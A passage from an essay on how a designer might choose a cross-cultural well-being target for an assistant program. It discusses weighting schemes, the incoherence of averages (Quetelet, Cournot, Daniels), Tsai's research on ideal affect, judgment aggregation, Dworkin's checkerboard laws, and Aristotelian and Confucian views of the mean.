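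But Penrose's reasoning does not carry over to averages, because every answer affects a mean, while a vote matters only when it decides the outcome. Someone in a country of *n* people who changes their answer moves the country's mean by 1/*n* of that change, so giving everyone the same influence requires weights proportional to population. The coin-tossing model is doubtful even for votes. In 2004 the political scientists Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared it with election results and found that elections with large electorates are not as close as it predicts.

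The designer can still weight each culture by the square root of its population, as a simple compromise between counting persons and counting peoples. Splitting a culture in half then multiplies its total weight, before rescaling, by about 1.4, compared with 2 under culture weighting and 1 under population weighting. Where the lines between cultures are drawn therefore matters less than under culture weighting, but it still matters. There is no special reason to choose the square root over, say, the cube root.

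The European Union has another way to count both people and the states they belong to. For most decisions, its Council of ministers needs the support of 55% of member states, together containing at least 65% of the Union's population. The designer could copy this rule for changes to a target, so that neither a few large cultures nor many tiny ones could impose a change alone. However, the rule would make the first target hard to replace, and someone would still have to choose that target.

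### Judging each life by its own ideal

Population weighting counts each person once in a mean, which gives everyone the same target. "Weighting by individual" can sound like the same method, but the own-ideal standard judges each person's life by that person's own ideal or trade-offs. It fits a conception of well-being that, according to *Determinants of Well-Being*, is standard in welfare economics, in which well-being depends on how far people's own preferences are fulfilled, whatever those preferences are.

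The two approaches can give different answers about who is doing worse. The *Supplemental Materials* give raw ratings of how much excitement people feel and how much they want. The midpoint between the two groups' ideals is 3.51.

| Group | Actual excitement | Ideal excitement | Shortfall from own ideal | Shortfall from 3.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 2.78 | 3.65 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
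| East Asians | 2.65 | 3.37 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

(The shortfalls from people's own ideals include only participants who rated both, so they differ slightly from the difference between the two averages.)

East Asians fall further short of the shared target, but European Americans fall further short of their own ideals, even though they feel more excitement. A government using the shared target might therefore spend money on the group that is closer to its own ideal. The choice of standard can change which group appears to fall further short, but the raw ratings may partly reflect different habits in using the scale, so they are not enough to determine which group really falls further short.

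Knowing people's ideals for separate feelings is not enough when they must trade one feeling for another. If a new job makes someone more excited but less calm, we also need to know how much each feeling matters to them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose asking people to make hypothetical choices. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and surveyed more than 4,600 Americans online.

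Each choice was between two options that differed in two to six aspects over the next four years. For example, one option might be somewhat better for a person's health and the other slightly better for their family's happiness, with everything else equal. People said which option they preferred and how strongly. A computer chose the aspects and the differences at random, so Benjamin and colleagues could estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices.

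These estimates serve as weights in an index of a person's well-being. If *x*₁ to *x*ⱼ are the levels of the aspects and *b*₁ to *b*ⱼ are their weights, the change in the person's well-being is approximately

Δ*U* ≈ *b*₁Δ*x*₁ + *b*₂Δ*x*₂ + … + *b*ⱼΔ*x*ⱼ

Weighting by individual produces a weighted sum, like an index that adds good fortune to contentment, but each person sets the weights for their own life. This removes one of the main objections to a weighted sum, as long as the weights really are that person's own.

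In the choices about people's own lives, the overall well-being of oneself and one's family had the largest weight, at 0.46. Being a good, moral person and living by one's values had a weight of 0.40, having a meaningful life 0.32, and freedom from stress 0.25, about twice the weight of freedom from anxiety. Life satisfaction ranked 11th and "how happy you feel" 39th, so a target made only of pleasant feelings would miss much of what these Americans said they wanted.

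These weights do not yet follow the own-ideal standard, because Benjamin and colleagues pooled everyone's answers. Each person made only 11 choices about their own life, far too few to estimate individual weights for over 100 aspects. They describe pooling as a compromise that governments should avoid when they can. Pooling can hide individual gains and losses. Suppose one person gives excitement a weight of 3 and calm a weight of 1, and another does the reverse. A change that adds one unit of excitement and removes one unit of calm makes the first person better off by 2 and the second worse off by 2. With the average weights of 2 and 2, the index shows no change for either of them.

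The method has other limits. Benjamin and colleagues drew their list only from English-language sources and acknowledge that this introduces cultural bias. People may also report the preferences they would like to have rather than the ones they have. Social status and power over others came near the bottom of the list, although other research suggests that people care a great deal about status. What people want for themselves can also differ from what they want policy to promote. Freedom of choice ranked ninth when people made choices about their own lives, but the corresponding freedom for everyone ranked first when they voted on national policies.

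The index is also reliable only for fairly small changes. Suppose a person's well-being is their excitement multiplied by their calm, and they have 4 of each. An extra unit of either is then worth the same, so the index adds the two and gives 8. If the person moves to 1 for excitement and 8 for calm, the index rises to 9 but their well-being falls from 16 to 8, because excitement becomes more valuable to them as they lose it and the old weights do not reflect this. For people like this, who prefer a balance to extremes, a fall in the index always means they are worse off, but a large rise need not mean they are better off. To find out, one would have to ask about their trade-offs again.

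### Equivalent income

Even with everyone's trade-offs, it is difficult to compare two people whose weights differ. The economists Koen Decancq, Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert have argued for doing so with equivalent income. This starts from a reference level for everything except income, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with good health, they would find exactly as good as the life they have now. If *y* is the person's actual income and *h* their actual health, the equivalent income *y*\* satisfies

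(*y*\*, good health) is as good as (*y*, *h*), in that person's own judgement.

Suppose Rosa and Tom each earn $30,000 a year and have the same chronic back pain. Rosa would give up $9,000 a year to be free of it, so her equivalent income is $21,000. Tom minds it less and would give up only $3,000, so his is $27,000. Ivan earns $24,000 and has no pain, so his equivalent income is $24,000. Rosa is the worst off, followed by Ivan and then Tom, although Ivan earns the least. Equivalent income is based on Rosa's and Tom's own judgements of their pain, so nobody has to decide how bad back pain is for people in general.

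It also doesn't require the three to use a happiness scale in the same way. This is an advantage over comparing reported satisfaction, because people's expectations of life can change. After five years of pain, Rosa might report the same satisfaction as before the pain began, but still be willing to give up $9,000 a year to be rid of it. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert would say that her preference, rather than her rating, shows how the pain affects her life by her own standards.

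The result depends on the reference level. If the reference were back pain instead of good health, Rosa and Tom would both have equivalent incomes of $30,000, since they already have back pain. If Ivan would need an extra $5,000 a year to accept the pain, his equivalent income would be $29,000, and he would be the worst off. One reason for choosing good health is that two healthy people then rank by income alone. It would be odd to call one of them worse off because of how they feel about an illness that neither has.

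Unlike with health, people disagree about which level of calm or excitement is best. The designer could use each person's own ideal as the reference. Suppose Hana and Luis each earn $30,000 a year. Hana would give up $2,000 of that for a calmer life, and Luis would give up the same amount for a more exciting one. Both have an equivalent income of $28,000.

The designer still has to choose weights to combine these figures into a measure of how the users are doing as a group. The case for counting each person equally is stronger here than it was when averaging ideals, because each person's figure already depends on their culture's ideals, even if that culture is small. The designer therefore has less reason to make an Icelander count 3,900 times as much as someone in China, but may want to give extra weight to people with low equivalent incomes, whatever their culture.

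The average for Hana and Luis is $28,000, and it would fall if either of them judged their own life to have gotten worse. It is a sensible measure of how well the program is serving them. But Hana and Luis have the same score and want opposite things, so the designer cannot use the average to find a kind of life that would suit them both. The program would have to identify which of them was asking before it could choose between a quiet walk and a street party.

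## Whether the average describes a life anyone could lead

Whatever weights the designer chooses, the average may combine parts that do not fit together in one life. Statisticians first argued about this problem in the nineteenth century, when they began to average measurements of human bodies.

### The average man

In an 1835 book, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet introduced the "average man", an imaginary person with the average height, weight, strength and other qualities of a whole population. According to History of Information's *Quetelet's Statistical Study of the "Average Man"*, he believed that the averages of large groups, even mixed ones, tend to stay stable as long as the causes behind them do.

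Quetelet also treated the average man as an ideal, writing that anyone with all the average qualities of their time would represent everything great, good and beautiful. He later compared the chest sizes of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers to many slightly inaccurate measurements of one statue. A designer who treats people's ideals as guesses at a single correct answer reasons in much the same way. The *average man* article in the statistics magazine Significance objects that an average is a property of a group, while Quetelet's idea treats it as a measurement of an ideal individual.

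The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot made a different objection in 1843. Even if every average is accurate, he argued, the averages may be incompatible with one another. His example was the right triangle. Take one with sides of 5, 12 and 13 and another with sides of 15, 8 and 17. Both obey Pythagoras's rule, since 5² + 12² = 13² and 15² + 8² = 17². The average sides are 10, 10 and 15, but

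10² + 10² = 200, while 15² = 225

so the average triangle is not a right triangle. Its largest angle is about 97°. More triangles would not help, because averaging right triangles of different shapes always makes the longest side too long.

Averaging the angles works better. The first triangle has angles of about 22.6°, 67.4° and 90°, and the second has angles of about 61.9°, 28.1° and 90°. The averages are 42.3°, 47.7° and 90°, which add up to 180°, so a right triangle with these angles exists, though it is not the triangle with sides of 10, 10 and 15. Averaging preserves the rule that the angles add up to a fixed total, but it usually breaks rules that involve squares. Whether an average life is possible therefore depends on how its parts are related.

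Cournot thought that the average sizes of an animal's organs could easily be incompatible with one another, or with the conditions in which the species lives. He concluded that Quetelet's average man was impossible, or at least that nobody had given a reason to think him possible. He accepted averages as descriptions, and noted that the average height of conscripts could reveal a change in a population's health. But he offered no measurements to show that an average heart could not work in an average body, so his argument establishes that averages can conflict, but not how often they do.

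### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at a US Air Force medical laboratory, counted how many men in a survey of 4,063 flying personnel were average on all of ten measurements that matter for clothing. He classed anyone within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean as approximately average on that measurement, a range that usually covered the middle 25% to 30% of the group. He went through the measurements in order, removing at each step everyone who was not average.

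| Measurement | Men still average on everything so far |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Only 3.5% of the men were average on the first three measurements, and none were average on all ten. Tall men tend to have long arms, so 143 men were average on the first three, compared with about 82 if the measurements were unrelated. If they were unrelated, we could multiply the shares of men who were average on each one, and about one man in 350,000 would be average on all ten.

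Even so, each measurement after the second removed about half or more of the remaining men. If every measurement after height had removed exactly half, about two of the 1,055 men would have been left at the end. The final count of zero is therefore partly luck, and another survey of the same size might have found one or two average men.

Hardly anyone is near the centre because a person has to be close to average on every measurement to be there. Squared distances add up across measurements, so someone who is one standard deviation from the mean on each of ten unrelated measurements is √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations from the centre overall. The average is still the point with the smallest total squared distance from everyone. Daniels checked 100 further measurements of one of the last two men and found that only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

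An average profile of ideal feelings would be similarly rare, even if the ratings were as closely related as body measurements. If Daniels's standard were applied to the eight kinds of feeling in the 2025 meta-analysis, and each kind after the first excluded only half of the remaining people, about 57 of the 31,034 participants would be average on all eight.

How much this matters depends on how closely a target has to fit. Daniels gave the example of a doorway as high as the average man, which would make about half the population stoop. A doorway for someone 6 feet 1 inch tall would let 95% of airmen through upright. A slightly short sleeve is only a nuisance. If missing one's ideal by half a point on several feelings is a similarly minor problem, a target can serve many people reasonably well without matching any of them.

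Daniels's result shows that a man who is average on all ten measurements is rare, but nothing in his data suggests that such a man could not exist or would be unhealthy. The result is therefore a warning about the holder test. The warning about the life test comes from Cournot's triangles.

### Feelings and the practices behind them

Cournot's objection applies to ideals if the feelings people want depend on how they live. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007), in *Influence and Adjustment Goals*, tested whether people who aim to influence others value excitement more and people who aim to adjust to others value calm more. They surveyed 225 European American, 198 Asian American and 145 Hong Kong Chinese students, who rated the importance of 64 goals in dealing with other people. The influence goals included "I have an impact on them", and the adjustment goals "I go along with what they want".

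The two main groups differed much more in some of these goals than in the feelings they wanted.

| Rating | European Americans compared with Hong Kong Chinese |
|---|---|
| Influence goals | Higher (*d* = 1.08) |
| Adjustment goals | Lower (*d* = 0.66) |
| Ideal excitement | Higher (*d* = 0.27) |
| Ideal calm | Lower (*d* = 0.39) |

These effect sizes may be somewhat too large, because the researchers excluded people with unusual scores and so reduced the spread within each group. Even so, a shared target for excitement (first row) would be less than 0.14 standard deviations from each group's average, while the groups' aims in dealing with other people (third row) would remain about a full standard deviation apart. The small gap between the groups' ideals for excitement can therefore make a compromise look easier than it is.

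The goals explained part of the difference in ideals. When Tsai and colleagues controlled for influence goals, the estimated gap in ideal excitement fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Controlling for adjustment goals reduced the gap in ideal calm by only about a quarter. Among individuals, the correlations were weak. Influence goals correlated with ideal excitement at .23 and adjustment goals with ideal calm at .15, accounting for about 5% and 2% of the variation, respectively.

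A survey also cannot show whether a goal leads to an ideal or the other way round, so the researchers ran three experiments in which they assigned people goals. In the first, 90 female students worked in pairs, with both partners from the same cultural group. One woman led. She arranged 12 cards with geometric figures in whatever order she liked and described each one, while her partner tried to match the order. After eight cards, the experimenter interrupted and asked both women how they would ideally like to feel.

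Tsai later summarised the findings as showing that people valued excited states more and calm states less when they wanted to influence others than when they wanted to adjust to them. This is better evidence that goals affect ideals than the survey is. However, leaders and their partners also had different tasks, as the leader gave descriptions and her partner worked out what she meant. The students were also rating what they wanted during a short task rather than over a typical week.

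The card task needs one person to set the order and another to follow it. If the designer averaged the two women's ideals, the result would suit someone who was half leading and half following, which neither woman was doing. The same can happen outside the laboratory. Suppose the excitement rating that suits a person on the five-point scale is 1 plus four times the share of the day they spend influencing others. Nora sells kitchens and spends three-quarters of her day persuading people, so a rating of 4 suits her. Ken looks after elderly patients and spends a quarter of his day influencing others, so a rating of 2 suits him.

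The average of 3 describes a possible life, since it is exactly right for someone who spends half the day influencing others. It resembles the average angles in this respect, because feelings and practices are related by a straight line and averaging both keeps them matched. But neither Nora nor Ken has that life, and the assistant program can only suggest how they spend their free time. Their jobs stay the same, so a target of 3 is one point too low for Nora and one point too high for Ken.

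Some practices cannot be averaged. If half of the drivers in a region keep to the left and half to the right, their average position is the middle of the road. Customs about who speaks first in a meeting, or whether guests wait to be invited to eat, may be similar, since they work only if most people follow the same custom.

The weak correlations suggest that feelings are more flexible. Many people who want a lot of excitement have little interest in influencing anyone, and an evening of dancing doesn't require them to. A mismatch between their practices and a shared target would probably be minor for most users, but it could be serious for someone whose work or family life depends heavily on one style, such as a nurse whose patients need her to be calm.

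### Majorities that contradict each other

A designer who tries to keep feelings and practices together by asking what a good life requires, and following the majority's answers, can still end up with incompatible answers. Suppose three cultures have equal votes. One holds that a good life requires both contentment and good circumstances, another that it requires only contentment, and the third that it requires only good circumstances. A majority then holds that contentment is required, and a majority holds that good circumstances are required, but a majority also denies that both are required.

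| Culture | Is contentment necessary? | Are good circumstances necessary? | Are both necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contentment only | Yes | No | No |
| Circumstances only | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each culture's own answers are consistent. Most of the three cultures say a good life needs contentment, and most say it needs good circumstances, but two of the three deny that it needs both.

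The designer could try to avoid the contradiction by asking each culture about particular lives. The majority's verdicts would then be consistent with one another, but they would require both contentment and good circumstances, a principle that two of the three cultures reject. All three cultures would call a fortunate and content life good, and none would call an unlucky and miserable life good. Only one would approve of a fortunate but miserable life, and only one of an unlucky but content life, so the majority would reject both.

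In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally, and settles each question by the same method, using only people's answers to that question. When the questions are connected as they are in the table, such a rule will sometimes produce a contradiction or leave a question unanswered.

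One solution is to vote only on the two separate requirements and deduce the answer to the last question. The target then requires both contentment and good circumstances. Another is to vote only on whether both are necessary. The answer is no, but the designer still doesn't know which one to drop. Whoever chooses the questions may therefore decide the target.

The contradiction does not always arise. If more than 75% of people accept each of two requirements, fewer than 25% reject each one, so more than half must accept both. In the example, only two-thirds accept each requirement. The designer can check the actual answers for this problem before choosing a remedy.

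The percentages are also consistent. Two-thirds of the cultures say contentment is necessary, two-thirds say good circumstances are, and one-third say both are. The inconsistency arises when the designer turns each share into a yes or no. Keeping the shares and building a target that is two-thirds committed to each requirement might seem better.

### Checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed compromises of this kind in *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose half of a country thinks abortion is wrong and the other half thinks forbidding it is wrong. A legislature could split the difference by forbidding abortion for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd years. Dworkin called such measures "checkerboard" laws.

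Dworkin thought that most people would reject this law, and that it is surprisingly hard to say why. The law gives both sides influence in proportion to their numbers, and people on either side might prefer it to losing completely, since it prevents half of what they regard as injustice. He answered that a government should act on a coherent set of principles, a requirement he called integrity. To defend the ban for some women, the government has to rely on a principle it denies when it permits abortion for others.

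An assistant program could make the same mistake by encouraging users born in even years to be content with what they have, while helping users born in odd years find better jobs and homes. Nobody thinks that a person's birth year determines what makes their life good. If a user asked why the program had never mentioned a job, the designer would have no answer that they could also give to every other user.

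An index that gives equal weight to contentment and circumstances treats every user alike, so it is not a checkerboard in this sense. A designer who believes that both matter in themselves can also defend it on principle. But if the designer chose the weights only because opinion was divided, that division doesn't explain why a particular life should score 0.5. Dworkin's objection then has some force, although people who value compromise over integrity may accept the index anyway.

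Dworkin accepted some arbitrary divisions, such as a town allowing factories in one district but not in another, or banning parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. A choice between calm and excitement often seems more like parking than abortion. Two friends who want different evenings can go to a concert this week and walk by a lake next week without either betraying a principle. The comparison fits less well for people who think one of the feelings is morally better. Tsai describes people as differing over which feelings are "good, moral, and virtuous", and someone who regards serenity as a virtue may not see it as something to trade for excitement.

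### People who hold both ideals

A combination of two cultures' ideals does not have to fall between them. In the 2006 study, Chinese Americans wanted as much excitement as European Americans did, and more calm than either European Americans or the participants in Hong Kong. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Americans' immigrant parents may have held more traditional ideas than the Hong Kong participants.

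The 2007 survey found a similar pattern among Asian Americans. The table shows its original ratings, from 1 to 5.

| Group | Ideal excitement | Ideal calm | Actual excitement | Actual calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 3.73 | 4.07 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Asian Americans | 3.72 | 4.26 | 2.76 | 3.09 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 3.20 | 3.88 | 2.45 | 2.91 |
| Midpoint of European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese | 3.47 | 3.98 | 2.67 | 3.01 |

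Asian Americans wanted more excitement and more calm than the midpoint would provide. A mixture of people with typical European American ideals and people with typical Hong Kong ideals could not produce these averages, because a mixture's average is always between the averages of its parts. Differences in how people use the rating scale do not seem to explain the result. On standardised ratings, Asian Americans averaged 0.64 for excitement and 1.01 for calm, while a mixture with the same average for excitement would average about 0.94 for calm.

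Wanting both excitement and calm is easier than feeling both. Asian Americans felt about as much calm as European Americans and slightly less excitement. Because their ideals were so high, they fell short of them by 0.96 points for excitement and 1.17 for calm, further than either of the other groups. In another study that Tsai describes, an eight-week meditation class made people value calm more but did not make them feel calmer.

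People might manage both by switching between settings. Tsai suggests that some Chinese Americans move between a Chinese setting at home and an American one at school or with friends, and that their ideals may change with the setting. When researchers asked people repeatedly during the day how they wanted to feel, Chinese American adults' answers varied more than European American adults' did. Someone who switches this way can pair each feeling with the practice that suits it, so they don't need a practice halfway between influencing and adjusting.

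The 2007 survey fits this explanation only in part. If Asian Americans got their ideal of calm from a habit of adjusting to others, they should have rated adjustment goals highly. But their average rating was 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the European American average of 1.34 and well below the Hong Kong average of 2.00. They may have learned to value calm from other parts of family life, or the ideal may have outlasted the practice that once supported it. Either way, feelings and practices are less tightly linked than the sides of a right triangle.

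East Asian Americans don't always hold both ideals fully, either. In the 2025 meta-analysis, their average for excitement is between those of European Americans and East Asians, while their average for calm is higher than both. Another study measured how much people wanted to have positive feelings and avoid negative ones, and Chinese Americans fell in the middle. Tsai reports that East Asian Americans' ideals sometimes resemble those of European Americans, sometimes those of East Asians, and sometimes fall in between.

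In some samples, the midpoint is close to a real group's average. It would still be a mistake to make that midpoint the target for people with two cultures by assuming they want something in between. The Asian Americans in the 2007 survey wanted more excitement and more calm than the midpoint would have given them.

### The mean in Aristotle and in Confucian thought

An ethical tradition can praise the mean without supporting averaging. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* defines virtue of character as a mean between excess and deficiency, as bravery is between recklessness and cowardice. But in Book II, chapter 6, Aristotle denies that the right amount is the arithmetical middle.

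If 10 is many and 2 is few, Aristotle says, then 6 is the arithmetic mean, because it is equally far from both. But if ten pounds of food is too much for a particular person and two pounds is too little, it does not follow that a trainer should order six. Six pounds might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for someone who has just begun to train. The trainer has to find the mean "relative to us", which depends on the person eating.

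Aristotle applies this to feelings as well. People can feel fear, confidence, anger, pity and pleasure too much or too little. They hit the mean when they feel them at the right times, about the right things, towards the right people, for the right reasons and in the right way. A weekly average leaves out almost all of this. Two people can be moderately angry on average, one because she is angry about a real injustice on Monday and the other because he is mildly irritated with his children every day.

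Aristotle also holds that some feelings and actions have no virtuous mean. Spite is bad in any amount, and adultery is wrong regardless of when or with whom it is committed. If some survey answers express spite, averaging them with kinder answers makes the result less spiteful, but the remaining spite is still bad.

The Confucian text closest to this idea is the *Zhongyong*, usually titled *The Doctrine of the Mean* in English and traditionally attributed to Zisi, a grandson of Confucius. Roger Ames and David Hall reject that English title in their translation, *Focusing the Familiar* (2001), partly because it invites readers to read Aristotle's ideas into the text. The first chapter of the *Zhongyong* describes a state of balance, or *zhong*, before joy, anger, sorrow and pleasure arise. When these feelings arise and each meets its proper measure, harmony results. The next chapter adds that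 the exemplary person finds the centre at the right time.

The right amount of a feeling need not be a moderate amount. When Confucius's favourite student, Yan Hui, died, the other students told Confucius that he was grieving too much. According to the *Analects*, he asked for whom he would grieve that way if not for this man. Under a program that steered everyone towards the average level of sorrow, people would have tried to console him too soon.

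One passage of the *Zhongyong* sounds much more like averaging. It praises the legendary ruler Shun, who loved to ask questions and examine what ordinary people said. He took hold of the two extremes and used the middle in governing the people. A designer could read this as advice to survey people and aim halfway between the most distant answers.

Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century scholar who made the *Zhongyong* one of the central texts of Confucian education, rejected that reading. He imagined a man who deserves a reward. Some people propose 10,000 pieces of gold, and others propose 1,000, 100 or 10. Zhu Xi says the ruler should give 10,000 if the man's service is worth 10,000, and 10 if it is worth 10. Finding the middle means weighing the whole range of proposals to see which one is right, not discarding the highest and lowest and splitting the difference.

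Mencius, the best-known Confucian after Confucius, made a related point in the fourth century BC. The philosopher Yang Zhu would not pluck a single hair to benefit the world, while Mozi would wear himself out from head to heel for it. A man named Zimo held to the middle. Mencius thought this was closer to the truth, but said holding to the middle without weighing the circumstances is no better than holding to one extreme.

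Surveys are still useful in these traditions, since Shun asked people what they thought and Aristotle's trainer would want to know what Milo usually eats. Both traditions also rely on someone with the judgement to decide what suits the case. A designer may reasonably doubt that a program has that judgement, or that users would accept its decisions about how much joy is proper for them. But neither tradition supports giving a grieving user and a user planning a wedding the same moderately cheerful suggestion.

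## Targets that do not average

A designer can set a target without averaging the cultures' ideals of happiness. The assistant program could promote only what every culture endorses, or help each user towards their own ideal. It could also provide things that people need for almost any ideal, such as health and money, without specifying the ideal.

### What every culture endorses

A shared core contains only what all the groups accept as part of a good life, so nobody has to live by a foreign ideal.

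Balance and peace are promising candidates. In its 2020 poll, Gallup asked people whether "the various aspects of your life are in balance" and whether they felt "at peace with your life", and had them rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The World Happiness Report used the answers of 95,182 people in 113 countries to estimate how balance and peace relate to the ladder rating. Its regression compares people within the same country and adjusts for more than 20 other characteristics, including income, health and friendships.

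People who said their lives were in balance rated their lives 0.37 points higher than people who did not, and people at peace rated theirs 0.46 points higher. By comparison, people with someone to count on rated their lives 0.57 points higher, and unemployed people rated theirs 0.38 points lower. The estimates differ by region. In the table, WEIRD countries are those in Western Europe plus the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

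| Characteristic | WEIRD countries | East Asia | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in balance | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| At peace with life | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Calm for much of yesterday | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Someone to count on | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Satisfied with one's freedom | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Health problem | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.30 |

Balance and peace are associated with higher ratings in all three regions, while the figures for calm are too small to distinguish from zero. The regression also adjusts for stress, worry and enjoyment, which may hide some of the effect of calm. Balance seems to matter more in East Asia and peace more in WEIRD countries. The margins of error suggest that these differences are not due to chance, but the East Asian figures come from only six countries, and margins based on so few tend to be too narrow.

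Adding balance and peace together makes the regions look more alike. People who answered yes to both questions rated their lives higher than similar people who answered no to both, by 1.02 points in WEIRD countries, 0.86 in East Asia and 0.79 elsewhere. Perhaps languages divide the same meanings differently between the two words, so that a Korean speaker's "balance" covers part of what an English speaker means by "peace". The World Happiness Report acknowledges that translation may have affected the answers. It also notes that being at peace *with* one's life suggests accepting it, which is different from having a peaceful one. Accepting one's life overlaps with rating it highly on the ladder question.

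A bigger problem with treating these results as evidence of a shared core is that a regression does not show what people endorse. In the same model, women rated their lives 0.25 points higher than men did, but nobody would make being a woman part of a welfare target. Gallup asked people whether they had balance, not whether they wanted it. People's own definitions of happiness are better evidence of what they endorse, and harmony was the most common inner state in those definitions in 11 of 12 countries. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since people who are satisfied with their lives may find balance more easily.

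### How thin the core can get

Even if every culture endorses balance, the designer may learn little from that. One user balances a demanding job with evenings at the gym, and another balances part-time work with caring for a parent. An instruction to promote balance does not help the program choose between a concert and a walk for either user. The World Happiness Report adds another ambiguity, since people may take balance and peace as states of mind or as descriptions of their circumstances. People may therefore agree widely on these words partly because the words can mean different things.

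A core also shrinks as the designer consults more cultures. Suppose a survey lists 50 possible ingredients of a good life, and each culture has a 90% chance of endorsing each one, independently of the others. The expected number that every culture endorses is

50 × 0.9^*k*

where *k* is the number of cultures. This is about 36 for three cultures, 6 for 20 cultures and less than one for 50. Real cultures influence one another, so the core would shrink more slowly, but adding a culture can never enlarge it. The core looks healthy in the regression partly because 84 very different countries make up "the rest of the world".

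A thin core can still be useful as a minimum. The table lists some candidates more practical than balance, such as having someone to count on. It would be fairly safe for an assistant to often suggest seeing friends in any of the three regions. The core could also rule out suggestions that leave people isolated or ill. The designer needs another target for everything else.

### Falling short of one's own ideal

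Under the own-ideal standard, the program can send one user to a street party and another to a lake. If the standard is good, people who are closer to their ideals should generally be doing better.

Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, found that students with a larger gap between how they felt and how they wanted to feel had more symptoms of depression. De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2015), in *Feeling right is feeling good*, summarise this result for European American and Hong Kong Chinese students, and add that the link held only for feelings central to each group's culture. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* describes the same gap as a person's distance from the feelings their culture values. But the students had rated what they themselves wanted, and the difference matters to a designer who must choose between a user's ideal and the local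 norm.

A gap can also predict depression when ideals play no part in it. Depressed people feel less excited and less calm, which widens the gap whatever they want. Suppose actual feelings correlate with depression at −*r* and with ideal feelings at *ρ*, while ideal feelings have no correlation with depression. If actual and ideal ratings are equally spread out, the correlation between the gap and depression is

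*r* / √(2 − 2*ρ*)

When *r* and *ρ* are both .5, this comes to .5, so the gap predicts depression exactly as well as actual feelings do, and asking people about their ideals adds nothing. To show that ideals matter, researchers have to compare people who feel the same but want different things, or change what people want.

In one experiment on exercise, researchers led some participants to value calm more. These participants enjoyed gentle exercise more than strenuous exercise, with each person doing only one kind, while a control group showed no such difference. How calm people usually felt did not predict whether they preferred calming activities to exciting ones. These results support suggesting activities that suit a user's ideals, although enjoying one session of exercise is much less than having a better life.

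### Fitting in with one's culture

Researchers have more evidence about a different kind of fit, between a person's traits or feelings and those of the people around them. In *On "Feeling Right" in Cultural Contexts*, Fulmer, Gelfand and colleagues (2010) studied more than 7,000 people in 28 societies. They proposed that being around similar people reassures a person that they are "all right", so a trait that generally goes with well-being should be more strongly linked to it where the trait is common.

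In the first study, 6,224 people in 26 societies rated their own extraversion and life satisfaction. The researchers estimated each society's extraversion from a separate survey in which people rated someone they knew well. The positive link between extraversion and life satisfaction was stronger in more extraverted societies. Adding a society's extraversion to the model reduced the unexplained variance by 4.4% for life satisfaction, 5.7% for positive emotions and 3.3% for general happiness. A second study found similar patterns for self-esteem with two other traits, eagerness to pursue gains and readiness to get moving, but it covered only nine countries.

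The advantage of being extraverted was smaller, on average, in societies where extraverts were less common, but these results do not show that introverts do better than extraverts there. Extraverts were more satisfied on average in 25 of the 26 societies. The correlation between extraversion and satisfaction was .26 in both Japan and the United States, although the Japanese participants rated themselves the least extraverted of all.

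Religion shows a similar pattern in a much larger sample. *The Well-Being Benefits of Person-Culture Match Are Contingent on Basic Personality Traits* (Gebauer, Eck and colleagues, 2020) analysed online answers from 2.67 million people in 102 countries. In the most religious countries, people who were one standard deviation more religious than their compatriots had self-esteem about 0.14 standard deviations higher. In the least religious countries, their self-esteem was still higher, but by only 0.04 standard deviations.

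Fitting in with their culture does not help everyone. Gebauer and colleagues found no benefit for assertive people who cared little about getting along with others. Among people who were open, outgoing, conscientious, emotionally stable and not very agreeable, those who fit in had slightly lower self-esteem. The participants had chosen to take an online personality test and were 25 on average, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations.

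De Leersnyder and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional situation, such as a time at work when they felt proud, and rate how strongly they felt each of 20 or more emotions. They correlated each person's ratings with a culture's average ratings for the same kind of situation. The correlation measures how closely the pattern of a person's feelings matches the average pattern, and ignores the overall strength of those feelings. If the average ratings for three emotions are 7, 5 and 1, a person who gives 4, 3 and 1 has a correlation of 1, which is a perfect fit.

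The situations in which emotional fit was associated with psychological well-being varied by country. In the United States, they were work situations that made people feel proud or irritated for themselves. In Korea, they were family situations that involved relationships with others. In Belgium, both kinds seemed to matter, and fit explained 3.7% of the variation in well-being beyond the control variables. An earlier paper, *Emotional fit with culture* (De Leersnyder, Mesquita and colleagues, 2014), found that people with better fit also had more satisfying relationships in all three countries.

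The Belgian result is the most dependable because it comes from 242 students. The American sample had only 30 people, 13 of whom described situations at work, and a model with several predictors can easily fit a chance pattern in so few answers. In Korea, the difference between family and work became statistically significant only after the researchers removed other predictors from the model.

The American data also show a risk in making the cultural norm a target. At home, people whose feelings were closer to the average had lower well-being. This came entirely from unpleasant situations, where the typical response was irritation and ill feeling, so fitting the norm meant sharing those feelings.

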